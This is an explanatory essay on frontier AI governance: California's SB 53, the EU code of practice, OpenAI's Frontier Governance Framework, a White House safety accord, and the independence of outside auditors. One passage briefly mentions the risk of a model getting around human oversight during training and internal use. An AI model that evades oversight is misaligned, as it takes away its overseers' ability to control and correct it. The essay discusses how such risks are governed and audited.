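California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A company can comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

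The law mostly holds companies to their own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI disagreed about what the framework required and said it had complied. Disputes like this give companies a reason to write vaguer promises, and a vague framework is also a poor basis for a safety case.

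The European Union goes further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The evaluators only report their findings, but under the AI Act the Commission can demand information, carry out its own evaluation and, as a last resort, restrict a model or take it off the market. The Commission can therefore reject a company's safety argument, but the company doesn't have to wait for its approval before releasing a model.

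OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The framework covers released models. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. Much of what worries Apollo and METR happens during training and internal use, so the reviews OpenAI has voluntarily agreed to may cover some risks that its legal paperwork does not.

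The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of how it keeps its commitments under the Accord. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

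The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired in December could start by learning how the company works, but would have no common standard for judging whether its controls were good enough. Because companies pick and pay their own auditors, they might also prefer ones they expect to be lenient. OpenAI has backed two California bills that could help, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

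An auditor could have real influence without a formal veto if investors or customers refused to deal with a company that failed its audit. They would need to see the auditor's conclusion and enough of the evidence to judge how seriously to take it. The terms that METR and Transluce accepted suggest that developers will readily agree to share the conclusion but will bargain hard over the evidence.
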